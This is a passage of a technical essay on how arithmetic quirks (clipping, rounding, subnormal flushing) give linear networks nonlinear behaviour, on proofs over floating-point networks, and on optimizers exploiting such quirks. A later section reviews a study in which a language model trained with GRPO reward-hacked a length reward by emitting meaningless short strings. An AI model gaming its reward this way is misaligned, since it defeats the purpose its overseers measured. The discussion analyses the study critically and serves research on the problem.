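Clipping does occur elsewhere in the untrained model, in the running total to which each block adds its output. A rough estimate that treats the blocks as independent puts the total's standard deviation at about 60 after the sixth layer, so a few per cent of its values would reach the limit.

Training can make clipping more common, since larger weights produce larger values. If the weights of the first matrix grew to three times their initial size, about 3% of the results would reach the limit. Rounding to whole numbers might also contribute nonlinearity. The rounding steps are small compared with a standard deviation of 20, but Murphy's networks learned from departures from linearity of about that relative size, and an evolution strategy scores copies of the network with the rounding effects included.

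Sarkar and colleagues report that the clipped additions were nonlinear enough for them to leave out the GRU's usual activation functions. Their ablations, which vary one part of the design at a time, cover only population size (the number of noisy copies) and the amount of text per step, so they don't test this claim.

A direct test would retrain the model with the 1,024 values between the two matrices stored as 32-bit integers, which removes the clipping there and changes nothing else. If the loss stayed the same, clipping in that block would be unimportant. A second run could restore the logistic function and hyperbolic tangent through lookup tables to measure how leaving them out affects the loss.

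### EGG's results and the Transformer baseline

Sarkar and colleagues trained EGG on the MiniPile text dataset with 16 sequences per step and populations from 2 to 2^20. The largest population reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte. They also trained a Transformer with the same number of layers, width and amount of text per step, using float32 and plain SGD, and it reached 3.58.

Bits per byte measure how uncertain a model is about the next byte. A loss of 3.40 is equivalent to choosing among about 11 equally likely bytes, and a loss of 3.58 to choosing among about 12. Both models are weak predictors, and the difference between them is modest.

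The comparison also favors EGG in two ways. EGG's best run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the Transformer's. The Transformer was also trained with plain SGD, a weak choice when developers normally use Adam or a variant of it. Even Murphy, with much smaller networks, found Adam much better than plain SGD. A stronger baseline would train the Transformer with tuned Adam and as much compute as EGG used, perhaps by making several passes over the text.

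The two models differ in design, number format and training method, so the gap of 0.18 bits cannot be attributed to any one of these differences. The experiment does show that evolution strategies can train an integer-only language model of nearly five million parameters, seven times as many as Foerster's network had, without explicit activation functions.

A population of 2 did much worse than larger ones on the same data. In the post that accompanied the first release, an eightfold increase in population lowered the loss by 0.4 bits per byte, and the largest population at the time, 2^18, reached a loss of 3.41 bits per byte. The later fourfold increase to 2^20 improved the best published figure by only 0.01.

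A shortage of text per step may explain the small improvement. In the ablations, a population of N copies needed about N/4,096 sequences per step to come close to its best result. At that ratio, 2^20 copies would need 256 sequences, sixteen times the number in the main experiment.

### Work since EGG

Moreira Mendes (2026) applied the same approach to control tasks in a Leiden University bachelor's thesis, *Scalable Evolutionary Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Integer-only Neural Networks*. The thesis compares int8 networks trained by a version of Sarkar and colleagues' method with float32 networks trained by PPO, a common gradient-based reinforcement learning method. Both kinds of network had three layers of 256 units, and each ran with ten random seeds on four small simulated tasks.

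The integer networks were competitive at balancing a pole on a cart and at using three possible actions to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. They were more stable than PPO in the long run at swinging up a pendulum, where PPO's performance collapsed. They did worse on a version of the car task with continuous control.

The thesis doesn't show whether clipping alone is enough, because its networks also apply an integer ReLU after each normalization. Every layer clips its output to the range from −127 to 127, as in EGG, but Moreira Mendes attributes all of the nonlinearity to the ReLU and normalization. A next experiment could run the same tasks without the ReLU. This would take little compute, because the thesis used a single consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

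Other follow-ups concern the training method more than the arithmetic. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies low-rank evolution strategies to networks whose units send all-or-nothing pulses, based on a threshold that the designer builds in. They reached about the same accuracy as ordinary evolution strategies in less time. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) is about understanding and improving low-rank evolution strategies at scale.

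## What networks without activation functions can compute, and what proofs about them must assume

A network without activation functions can compute only an affine map in exact arithmetic. Hwang and colleagues proved in a paper for CAV 2025, a software verification conference, that such networks can compute any function the number format can express when they run in floating-point arithmetic. Most proofs about networks treat the network as a map on real numbers, so they may describe a function that the machine does not compute.

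### The theorem

The theorem applies to any function f that takes d numbers between −1 and 1 and returns one number. For each such function, there is a floating-point network that returns exactly the float (floating-point number) nearest to f(x) for every float input x in that range.

The theorem holds for most activation functions in common use. It also holds for the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and so makes the network linear.

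Classical universal approximation theorems show only that networks can approximate continuous functions, and they exclude the identity as an activation function. The floating-point theorem also covers functions with jumps, and its networks match the target exactly. This is possible because there are finitely many inputs. Float32 has 2,130,706,433 numbers from −1 to 1, so a function of one such number can be written as a table with about 2.1 billion rows.

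In a follow-up paper, *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) strengthened the result by proving that four layers are enough, whatever fixed order the machine uses to add the terms of a weighted sum. For the identity activation, the inputs can be any float32 numbers with absolute value below 2^126.

They also found that some activation functions do worse than the identity. In float32, no network with a correctly rounded cosine can return different outputs for 0 and 2^-149 if it must also handle inputs up to 2^26, even though cosine works as an activation function in the classical theory. The cosine is so flat near zero that the first layer gives both inputs the same value, and later layers cannot separate them. A weight large enough to separate them elsewhere on the curve would overflow on the larger inputs.

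### Any halting program from additions and multiplications

Hwang and colleagues derive a corollary about programs that take a fixed number of finite floats, always halt, and return finite or infinite floats. Even if such a program uses loops, branches and arbitrary floating-point operations, another program can produce the same outputs using only floating-point addition, multiplication and constants, in a fixed sequence of instructions without loops or branches.

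This is again because the number of inputs is finite. A program that always halts on these inputs computes a finite table, however complicated its code, and additions and multiplications can reproduce any such table. This property is much weaker than Turing completeness, which concerns inputs of unlimited length.

The corollary does not extend to infinite inputs. Once a value is infinite, adding or multiplying by a constant never makes it finite again, so these programs cannot, for example, return 1 for infinity and 0 for everything else.

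### How rounding makes a step function

The proof first builds a step function, which returns 0 up to some threshold and 1 above it. The version in the proof of the corollary uses no activation function at all. Let ω be 2^-149, the smallest positive float32 number. One round of the construction adds ω to the input and then halves the result. Rounding does the rest, with ties going to the even multiple of ω:

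| Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Then times 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6ω | −2ω | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ω | ω | ω | ω | ω |
| 7ω | 4ω | 2ω | 2ω | ω |

Repeated rounds bring all negative inputs to zero and all positive inputs to a tiny positive number. Each round roughly halves a large input, so about 280 rounds are enough for any finite float32 number.

The last column corrects an error in the published proof, according to which every positive input ends at ω. An input of 2ω stays at 2ω, because (2ω + ω)/2 = 1.5ω is a tie and rounds to the even neighbour, 2ω. A final multiplication by 0.6 maps both ω and 2ω to ω and leaves 0 unchanged, so the theorem still holds.

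The network multiplies ω by 2^149 to get 1, in two stages because 2^149 exceeds the float32 range. This produces a step at zero. To put the step at another threshold z, the network first subtracts z from x. This works because, with gradual underflow, x − z is zero only when x equals z. For very large thresholds, the network must halve x and z before subtracting to avoid overflow.

The main theorem must also cover other activation functions, so its proof squeezes values towards an ordinary-sized number instead. Repeated scaling pulls values on one side of a threshold towards one float and values on the other side towards the next float up, and rounding removes the remaining differences.

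### From steps to any function

The rest of the construction combines steps:

1. To test whether x lies between a and b, add a step that is 1 when x is at least a and a step that is 1 when x is at most b. The sum is 2 inside the interval and 1 outside, so another step with a threshold of 1 gives the answer.
2. To test whether a point lies in a d-dimensional box, run the interval test on each coordinate and add the results. The sum is d only if every test succeeds, and one more step detects this.
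3. To test whether a point lies in an arbitrary set of inputs, add the tests for all the boxes inside the set and check whether the sum is positive.
4. To produce the target function, add suitable multiples of the set tests.

For XOR on two bits, the box tests for (0, 1) and (1, 0) are enough, and the output is their sum.

Rounding complicates these sums. In float32, a running sum of 1s stops growing at 2^24, about 16.8 million, because 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24. With more coordinates than that, the network has to add the results in groups. In the third step, the same effect helps because it can keep a sum over a vast number of boxes from overflowing.

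If the network only had to match the target at every input, the fourth step could be a lookup table with one box per input. The network would multiply each box test by the desired output and add the products. Only one term would be nonzero, so the sum would be exact.

Hwang and colleagues use a less obvious sum because they also want the network to be easy to analyse. For a target that is never negative, they list the floats upward from zero as z1, z2, z3 and so on. For each zi, they add the gap between zi and the previous float to the output for every input whose target value is at least zi. If the target value is z3, the output is the sum of the first three gaps, which is z3.

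### What the theorem does not provide

The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. Constructing them this way requires knowing the target's value at every input, so the network provides nothing that a table of those values would not. The proof does not show that evolution strategies, backpropagation or any other training method would find such weights.

There is some reason to expect trained networks to differ from those constructed in proofs. A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, and many theoretical constructions need the number of pieces to grow exponentially with depth. *Limitations of neural network training due to numerical instability of backpropagation* (Karner, Kazeev and Petersen, 2023) proves that, under assumptions about the size of the training updates, gradient descent in floating-point arithmetic is very unlikely to produce or keep that many pieces.

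The networks are also enormous. Without activation functions, a single step function takes about 560 layers, two for each round, and a box test chains three step functions. Park and colleagues' construction needs only four layers, but no construction can avoid the size. A single network design that can represent every function of one float32 input between −1 and 1 needs at least as many weights and biases as there are possible input values, about 2.1 billion. With fewer, there would be more functions than ways to set the weights and biases. For functions of 784 inputs, as in MNIST, the minimum would exceed 10^7313. XOR needed only a few weights because it is a simple function with four possible input pairs.

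The theorem assumes standard rounding to the nearest float, with subnormal numbers, so it doesn't describe Foerster's network, which depended on flushing subnormals to zero. As stated, the theorem is false on a machine that treats subnormal inputs as zero, because no network there can return different outputs for 0 and 2^-149. Every operation gives the same result for both. A similar theorem restricted to normal inputs might hold on such a machine, but Hwang and colleagues don't prove one.

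The original theorem also assumes that terms are added from left to right. Park and colleagues allow any fixed order, but both theorems assume that each product is rounded before it is added. Fused multiply-add instructions skip that rounding, so neither theorem directly covers a GPU's matrix products.

### A correct proof about the wrong network

The small XOR network based on flushing, whose two units almost cancel on paper, shows what can go wrong with a proof. In exact arithmetic the network is affine, so it satisfies

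f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(0, 1) + f(1, 0).

A proof takes one line. It is just as easy to prove the stronger statement that, for inputs between 0 and 1, the output never exceeds 0.0000001 in size. But with flushing on, the machine computes XOR, so the left side of the equation is 0, the right side is 2, and the output reaches 1, which is ten million times the proven limit.

Both proofs are correct for the function that the weights define on real numbers, but the user runs a different function, computed in floating-point arithmetic. Published work, including *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), has found that proofs over the real numbers can fail for deployed networks.

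Conventional networks have the same problem. Hwang and colleagues discuss a small ReLU network from an earlier proof over the reals, which returns the smaller of two numbers x and y by computing

½·(ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)).

For x = 1 and y = 2^-25, the network should return the minimum, 2^-25. In float32, both x + y and x − y round to 1, so it returns 0. A larger proof that relies on this network to return the minimum no longer holds.

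### How far rounding can move a weighted sum

For most networks the difference between the two functions is small, and numerical analysts have a standard way to bound it, which Murray applies to neural networks. Each float32 operation returns the exact result times (1 + δ), plus an absolute error η from underflow. The relative error δ is at most 2^-24 in size. With gradual underflow, η is at most 2^-150 in size for a multiplication and zero for an addition.

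A weighted sum of n terms involves n products and n − 1 additions. Each product picks up one relative error when the machine rounds it, and at most one more from each addition. It therefore ends up multiplied by at most n factors of the form (1 + δ). Adding the effects together gives

|computed − exact| ≤ γ·(|w1·x1| + … + |wn·xn|) + (1 + γ)·n·2^-150,

where γ = (1 + 2^-24)^n − 1. The bound holds for any order of addition, provided that nothing overflows.

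For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, γ is about 4.7 × 10^-5, and the underflow term is about 5 × 10^-43. With Foerster's initial weights and pixels from 0 to 1, the absolute values of the terms sum to about 4.1 on an average image, so the computed first-layer value is within 0.0002 of the exact one. Typical values in that layer are around 0.5, so a proof needs only a small margin to allow for the error.

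The bound depends strongly on the format. In 16-bit half precision, δ can be as large as 2^-11, and γ for 784 terms rises to 0.47, which allows an error of up to 47% of the total size of the terms. Little can be proved from a bound this loose, even though the actual errors are usually much smaller.

### Where the bound stops helping

The relative part of the bound is unaffected when a network scales its values down by 2^125, because the error shrinks along with the values. The underflow part does not shrink. To compare it with values at the ordinary scale, multiply it by 2^125:

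| Setting | Largest underflow error in one operation | After multiplying by 2^125 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual underflow | 2^-150 | 2^-25, about 0.00000003 |
| Flush to zero | just under 2^-126 | just under 1/2 |

With gradual underflow, the bound is still useful at this scale. The 512 products in a second-layer sum add at most 0.000015 of underflow error in total, so the scaled network provably stays close to its affine version.

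With flushing, one operation can lose almost 1/2, which is about the typical size of a hidden value. Murray notes that flushing changes only the absolute constants in the theory and that the new bound is still correct, but this bound barely constrains the output. If each of the 512 first-layer values is off by up to 1/2, a second-layer sum with the published initial weights could be off by about 13 in the worst case, while typical second-layer values are about 0.6.

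With a very large bias, the relative part of the error bound becomes the problem instead. The rounding construction from the previous section adds C = 12,582,912 to a value between 0 and 0.6. Since the sum is about the size of C, the bound allows an error of 2^-24 × C = 0.75, which is larger than the value itself. Subtracting C later does not remove any such error.

The same thing can happen without flushing or a large bias. Karner and colleagues describe a purely linear network in float64 that should return its input, but its output has an error as large as the correct answer. The network builds up large values over several layers and then subtracts them from one another. By their formula, eight layers of 65 units are enough, with no weight larger than 16.

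### What a sound proof needs

One way to make a proof sound is to keep the real-number argument and add a limit on how far the machine can stray from it. If every output is within E of its exact value, the affine identity for the four pairs of bits becomes

|f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) − f(1, 0)| ≤ 4E.

For the XOR network at the ordinary scale, the standard bound makes 4E a few millionths. For the flushed network, the left side is 2, so any valid E must be at least 1/2.

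To find such a limit for a whole network, the proof has to work through it layer by layer. Murray's method tracks the largest size that a layer's exact values can reach and the largest deviation of the machine's values from them. At each layer, it multiplies the incoming deviation by roughly the most that the layer's weights can stretch a vector, then adds the layer's own rounding error. The proof needs upper limits on the values because the rounding error depends on their size. These limits are also needed to rule out overflow, because the error formula fails once a value becomes infinite.

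At the other end of the range, the proof must show either that nonzero values never become small enough to underflow or that the resulting loss is harmless. Ruling out underflow is often impossible, since a sum of positive and negative terms can be arbitrarily close to zero. It is usually easy to show that the loss is harmless, because a loss of 2^-126 cannot matter in an ordinary network. It matters in Foerster's network because the last line of the code multiplies by 2^125. A sound proof has to treat that multiplication as part of the network, even though it cancels in exact arithmetic.

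It is less clear whether this is practical for large networks. *TAO* (2025) computes error bounds separately for each operation and describes carrying them through a deep network as impractical. Murray carries them through, but for fairly small networks of fully connected layers. On those networks, the method checked inputs in milliseconds and lost few certificates by allowing for rounding, except on CIFAR-10.

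Murray's theory builds on LAProof, a library of computer-checked proofs about linear algebra that already covers part of this work. According to *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), LAProof includes error bounds for matrix products that account for underflow.

A proof can instead reason about the machine's own operations rather than real arithmetic. It must then specify everything that can change a result: the number format, the rounding rule, the treatment of subnormals, the order of addition and any fused instructions. With these fixed, the network is a fully determined function on a finite set of inputs. Running the network four times is enough to prove or refute a claim about four inputs. A claim about a whole range of inputs needs another method, because even a small box around an MNIST image contains too many floating-point inputs to test one by one.

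### Interval analysis with floats

Interval analysis starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input and carries them through every operation to get limits on the output. Hwang and colleagues define it on floats, using the same rounded operations as the network. To add a constant to a range, for example, the analysis adds it to both ends and rounds each result. This is sound because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so if x is at most y, then the rounded x + C is at most the rounded y + C.

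The XOR network with the large constant is a good test. It outputs x1 + x2 − 2·R, where R is what remains of 0.3·x1 + 0.3·x2 after the machine adds C and subtracts it again. Let x1 be 0 and let x2 range from 0.9 to 1:

| Quantity | Limits in exact arithmetic | Limits in float32 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| 0.3·x1 + 0.3·x2 | 0.27 to 0.3 | 0.27 to 0.3 |
| after adding C | C + 0.27 to C + 0.3 | C to C |
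| after subtracting C | 0.27 to 0.3 | 0 to 0 |
| output | 0.3 to 0.46 | 0.9 to 1 |

The analysis in exact arithmetic puts the output below 0.5, but the machine never returns less than 0.9. The floating-point analysis gives the right range.

Interval analysis can be very imprecise over larger input ranges. If both inputs run from 0 to 1, the float limits on the output are −2 and 2, while the true outputs lie between about −0.33 and 1.67. The limits are too wide because the analysis lets x1 + x2 and R vary independently, although both depend on the same inputs. Splitting the input square into smaller boxes tightens the limits but takes more computation.

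In their full theorem, Hwang and colleagues prove that for any target function, some network matches it exactly and also makes interval analysis exact, so that the limits on every box are the target's true minimum and maximum. They add up gaps between floats because, with a plain lookup table, the analysis of a large box would add together the outputs of many different inputs and give a limit far too high.

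A classifier is robust if small changes to an input do not change the predicted class. The theorem by Hwang and colleagues implies that if a robust classifier exists, so does a network that makes the same predictions and whose robustness interval analysis can prove. In practice, they cite accuracies above 99% on CIFAR-10 for ordinary networks and below 63% for the best provably robust ones. Their theorem implies that this gap does not come from a limit on what provably robust networks can represent, but it does not provide a way to train better ones.

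Rounding each limit exactly as the network does makes the limits valid for one particular sequence of operations. A more cautious method rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. In the table's example, the range after adding C becomes C to C + 1, and the output range becomes −1.1 to 1, which contains both the exact answers and the answers the machine computes.

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) presents GPUPoly, a verifier that uses outward rounding and widens every sum a little further to cover all possible orders of addition. This doubles the memory, more than doubles the number of operations, and rules out standard matrix libraries. In Murray's tests at float32, the allowance for rounding also made GPUPoly lose most of its certificates on most of the models.

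Even outward rounding does not automatically cover flushing. In the flushed XOR network, the second unit equals 0.8 × 2^-126 when one input is on. An analysis that keeps subnormals surrounds this value with its two nearest neighbours, and that range does not include zero, which is what a flushing machine returns. An analyst who knows about the flushing setting can easily fix this by extending every range that includes a nonzero number smaller than 2^-126 in magnitude so that it also includes zero.

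A proof should therefore state the arithmetic it assumes, and the machine should be tested to confirm that it follows that arithmetic. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026), which certifies the stability of dynamical systems, assumes float64 with rounding to nearest and gradual underflow, and includes published checks of those assumptions. In float32, one can check for gradual underflow by subtracting 2^-126 from 1.5 × 2^-126 and seeing whether the result is nonzero. In Foerster's setup, the check would have to cover both TensorFlow's own operations and the matrix library.

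## When an optimizer will make use of an arithmetic quirk

All computer arithmetic has quirks, yet most training runs never come to depend on them. An optimizer is likely to make use of a quirk when four conditions hold:

1. The score comes from running the network on a machine that has the quirk.
2. The optimizer changes the network in response to that score.
3. Using the quirk can raise the score.
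4. Improving steps lead from the starting point to a network that uses the quirk.

An optimizer that follows improving steps will then reach the quirk, even if nobody knows it exists, unless other improvements take the optimizer elsewhere first.

### How the 2017 network met the conditions

ES scored each noisy copy of Foerster's network by running it with TensorFlow's flushing operations, so flushing could influence every update. If Foerster had merged each copy's three matrices before scoring it, ES could have found only affine maps. Flushing very probably also raised the score, since the trained network's accuracy was far above what linear classifiers usually reach.

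Foerster set up the conditions for underflow by hand. The published code contains the line "scaling = 2**125" and does not make this constant trainable. OpenAI's post describes the successful run as using ES and "ensuring that the activations are sufficiently small". With that scaling, flushing was already happening before the first update. ES found weights that used underflow, an effect Foerster had already discovered and built into the setup.

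### Starting at ordinary scale

Suppose Foerster had replaced 2^125 with 2^k, started at k = 0, and let ES adjust k along with the weights. The network would begin at ordinary scale, and ES would have to find the underflow range.

The exponent has to be adjustable because ES could not realistically reach the underflow cutoff by changing the weights alone. It would have to make the first layer's weights tiny and the last layer's huge. Noise of size 0.002, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, would be about 10^36 times as large as those first-layer weights, so no noisy copy of the network would stay near the cutoff.

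At the ordinary scale, the cutoff for a given k is 2^(k − 126). With the published initial weights and an average image, the first layer behaves as follows:

| k | Cutoff | First-layer values set to zero | Variance that the best straight line leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^-38 | practically none | practically none |
| 100 | 0.000000015 | 0.0000025% | practically none |
| 120 | 0.016 | 2.6% | 0.001% |
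| 122 | 0.063 | 11% | 0.06% |
| 123 | 0.125 | 21% | 0.5% |
| 124 | 0.25 | 40% | 3.6% |
| 125 | 0.5 | 71% | 23% |
| 126 | 1 | 97% | 78% |

The score does not change in any useful way for the first hundred steps. At k = 100, only about one first-layer value across the 60,000 training images would fall below the cutoff, and flushing would change it by less than 0.00000002.

In Murphy's rounding networks, an unexplained variance of 0.06% barely helped on images, while 0.12% helped a good deal. As a rough guide, this puts the start of the useful range at about k = 122 or 123. The range ends at about 126, since k = 127 would set nearly every value to zero.

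A copy with k = 1 scores the same as an otherwise identical copy with k = 0, so the true ES slope along k is zero. Because the copies also differ in their other weights, the estimated slope would not be exactly zero, and k would wander at random. If each update moved k by 1 in a random direction, it would typically end up about 45 steps from the start after 2,000 updates, the length of Zhang and colleagues' run. Reaching a typical distance of 122 would take about 15,000 updates, and half of those walks would go the wrong way, towards overflow.

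Much larger noise in k would not solve the problem. With a standard deviation of 60, about 4 copies in 1,000 would fall between 122 and 126. Another 18 would fall above 126, where the network outputs almost all zeros, and about as many would fail at the opposite end of the float32 range. The failed copies lose far more accuracy than the useful ones could gain, so ES would tend to keep k near the middle of the range.

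The score might also dip just before the cutoff. By the time k got there, the other weights would have adapted to a linear network, and flushing would distort the values they depend on until ES could refit the weights.

A dip in performance does not always stop a search, so "improving steps" is a slightly too strict condition. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. In about half of the populations, programs evolved that could test whether two 32-bit numbers were equal. Some of their ancestors had harmful mutations, two of which halved the program's fitness. Avida keeps many separate programs, so a worse one can survive long enough for a later mutation to make it useful. ES keeps only one set of weights, so it can cross a dip only if its noise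 reaches the other side.

Whether an optimizer reaches the useful range therefore depends on the search method as well as the score. A genetic algorithm could start with 1,000 networks and give each a random k between −126 and 127. About 20 of them would begin in the useful range, and selection could then favor those networks. ES could also reach the range if it started close enough, for example at k = 121. Running ES from several starting values would show how close it has to start.

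### A circuit that used unplanned physics

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a search that found an unplanned effect without being started where that effect occurs. The quirk was physical rather than arithmetic, but the same conditions apply.

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with logic cells and connections that software can reconfigure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use only 100 cells, with no clock or outside components. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves the circuit had to time, and many people thought the task was impossible.

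A genetic algorithm kept 50 candidate circuits, each encoded as 1,800 bits. It loaded every candidate onto the real chip, measured its output, and bred the next generation from the better ones by recombination and mutation. The last visible errors disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped the run after two to three weeks, at about generation 5,000.

Thompson fixed cells at constant values, one after another, to see which ones the circuit needed. Only 32 mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet fixing them still made the circuit worse. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

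Thompson's score rewarded gradual progress on the task. It measured the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones, so a slightly better circuit scored slightly higher. Earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, had failed. Thompson also had to calibrate the measurement so that a circuit that merely copied its input would score zero, because the search otherwise got stuck on such circuits. But the score did not favour coupling between unconnected cells, and the starting circuits were random. In the 2017 network, by contrast, the designer chose the effect and the search only fitted weights to it.

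### Overflow and other numerical accidents

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes from people who work with evolutionary algorithms. Four of them involve numerical errors or limits:

| Search | Basis of the score | What the search found | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Feldt's aircraft brakes, 1997 | smooth, safe stops in a simulator | forces so large that the calculation overflowed and gave zero | nearly perfect scores almost immediately |
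| Karl Sims's swimming creatures, 1994 | swimming | fast twitches that gained energy from simulation errors | impossible speeds |
| Five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, 1997 | games won | moves so far away that opposing programs ran out of memory | opponents crashed |
| The Atari game Q*bert, 2018 | points | a sequence of moves after which points kept accumulating | nearly a million points, against a previous best of about 24,000 |

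The Q*bert score counter goes up to 99,999 and rolled over many times, but this overflow was a by-product of the large score. The points came from a separate bug that even the game's original developers didn't know about.

The aircraft story is the closest to the 2017 case because the fault was in how a program handled numbers of extreme size. Feldt was evolving programs to control the brakes on a cable that catches landing aircraft. They succeeded suspiciously fast. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, then checked the simulator. An enormous braking force had overflowed to zero, so the simulator calculated no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

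A float that overflows normally becomes infinity. Lehman and colleagues say that numbers too large to store "roll over" to zero, which is how integers can behave. The zero may have come from a later step, such as dividing by infinity. Or the program may have subtracted infinity from infinity, which gives an invalid value, and any test of whether such a value exceeds a safety limit returns "no".

Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, reports much worse results from the same project. The best of 80 evolved controllers failed 392 of 10,000 simulated landings, so the simulator had presumably been repaired. Feldt warns that the scoring code must be free of errors because it is a "single point of failure" for all the programs.

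The reason the search could reach the quirk is fairly clear in three of these cases. Feldt's programs were formulas built from operations such as multiplication and division, and each run used a population of 1,000. A few nested multiplications can produce an enormous number, so some of the first random programs may already have caused an overflow. The five-in-a-row network chose its moves through units with an exponential activation function, which turned modest changes in its weights into huge changes in the position it chose.

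Sims's creatures probably had a gradual path. The simulator used Euler's method, which moves a simulation forward in short time steps and holds the speeds and forces constant during each one. Applied to a weight on a frictionless spring, this method multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + (hω)²,

where h is the length of the step and ω is the rate of oscillation in radians per second. If hω is 0.01, the spring gains 0.01% of its energy per step. A spring that oscillates ten times as fast gains 1%. The creatures were more complicated than a spring, but a slightly faster twitch would likewise have yielded slightly more free energy and a slightly better score. Starting from k = 0, Foerster's network would have had no such slope to follow.

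The collection doesn't show how often any of this happens. Its editors picked the best stories from 90 submissions, which would not have included searches that ran normally.

### Is evolution special?

All of Lehman and colleagues' stories involve evolution, which is unsurprising because they advertised for them on mailing lists about digital evolution. But any method that responds to measured results can make use of a quirk. Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries actions and makes the well-rewarded ones more likely, can do this, and so can a person who adjusts settings by hand and keeps whatever scores best.

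Where the quirk is matters more than whether the method is evolutionary. If the quirk is in a simulator, as with Feldt's brakes, RL meets the second condition as fully as ES does, because it needs only the simulator's reward, not its derivatives. If the quirk is inside the network, RL usually relies on backpropagation to turn rewards into weight changes. Its updates then amount to a straight-through gradient, whose slopes don't account for flushing.

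ES improves the same network that it runs. Sarkar and colleagues count this as an advantage because ES can train a model in the number format the model will use afterwards, while backpropagation needs special care in low-precision formats. It also means that the search can exploit any quirk of that format.

However, in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) found less reward hacking with evolution strategies than with reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The team trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion parameters, to give shorter answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. For "Name one primary color", the shortest correct answer was "Red", but any three characters would have earned the same reward.

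The RL method was GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. With no penalty, or with a weight of 0.01 on it, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. With weights of about 0.017 and 0.046 it did not. ES had no penalty at all and produced no such answers, while earning similar rewards:

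| Method | Penalty weight | Average reward | Average drift from the original model | Hacking observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.86 | yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.35 | yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.59 | no |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.38 | no |
| ES, smaller noise | none | 0.889 | 0.27 | no |
| ES, larger noise | none | 0.919 | 0.81 | no |

(The averages leave out the models that hacked the reward.)

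This difference is real, but the evidence is limited to one task and one model, with four runs per setting and eight ES runs in all. If ES hacked the reward in 30% of runs, all eight would still be clean about 6% of the time. Hacking also offered little advantage on this task, since nonsense scored no higher than a correct answer of the same length. A harder test would give the hack a higher reward than honest work. The ICML 2026 poster by Qiu and colleagues still lists "less tendency to reward hacking" among the advantages of ES, based on the same conciseness task.

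Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations but have tested neither directly. GRPO makes a random choice at every word or symbol, which gives it many chances to find a hack and then reinforce it. ES looks for weights whose noisy copies also score well, so the noise would break a hack that works only for one exact set of weights.

The second explanation would protect ES against narrow exploits but not broad ones. Suppose an exploit adds 1 to the score only when a certain weight lies within a range 0.001 wide. With noise of 0.1, at most about 0.4% of the copies fall in that range, so the exploit adds at most about 0.004 to the average score. In the 2017 network, however, every noisy copy used the same scaling constant and flushed small values to zero, so averaging over the copies did not hide the effect. The Q*bert agent is a more direct counterexample, because the team that trained it used a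 simple form of ES.

### Exploit or use

People tend to call an optimizer's use of a quirk an exploit, which describes the designer's plans more than the optimizer. Feldt (2002), in *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, points out that a failure has no meaning without a specification. When a system and its specification disagree, the error may be in either one.

Suppose two engineers run the 2017 network's weights on the same machine. One specified a linear model, perhaps to read each pixel's influence from the merged matrix or to rely on a proof that assumes linearity, so the flushing is a fault for them. The other specified a classifier that gets at least 96% of the test images right, and the flushing is part of how it works. Switching subnormals on would give the first engineer a linear model, though perhaps a very inaccurate one, but would probably break the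 second engineer's classifier.

By this standard, Foerster used the quirk, since the experiment was meant to get nonlinear computation out of a linear network. Integer clipping in EGG is also a use. Feldt's overflow was an exploit because the specification concerned real aircraft, which had to stop within 335 metres without subjecting the pilot to more than 2.8 g.

Thompson's circuit lies somewhere between the two. The chip's makers intended its cells to work as digital logic, but the circuit relied on coupling between cells that their model of the chip excluded. This was still within Thompson's specification, because he had deliberately left the search free to use any physical behaviour of the silicon, without knowing which behaviour it would be.

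None of these cases requires the optimizer to have intent. The ES update is the same calculation whether or not Foerster knew about underflow. Thompson makes a similar point about the chip, that evolution has no information about the designers' intention for the transistors to act as logic gates, so it uses whatever the transistors happen to do.

### What it costs to depend on a quirk

Weights fitted to a quirk can fail when the hardware or its settings change. Thompson measured this for the evolved circuit by loading the final population into a different 10 × 10 area of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another circuit scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and the search fully recovered within 100 more generations.

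Temperature also affected the circuit, which worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that it had been exposed to during evolution. Its output became unsteady for one tone at 43 °C and for the other at 23.5 °C. Lehman and colleagues say that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab, which makes it sound more fragile than Thompson found it to be.

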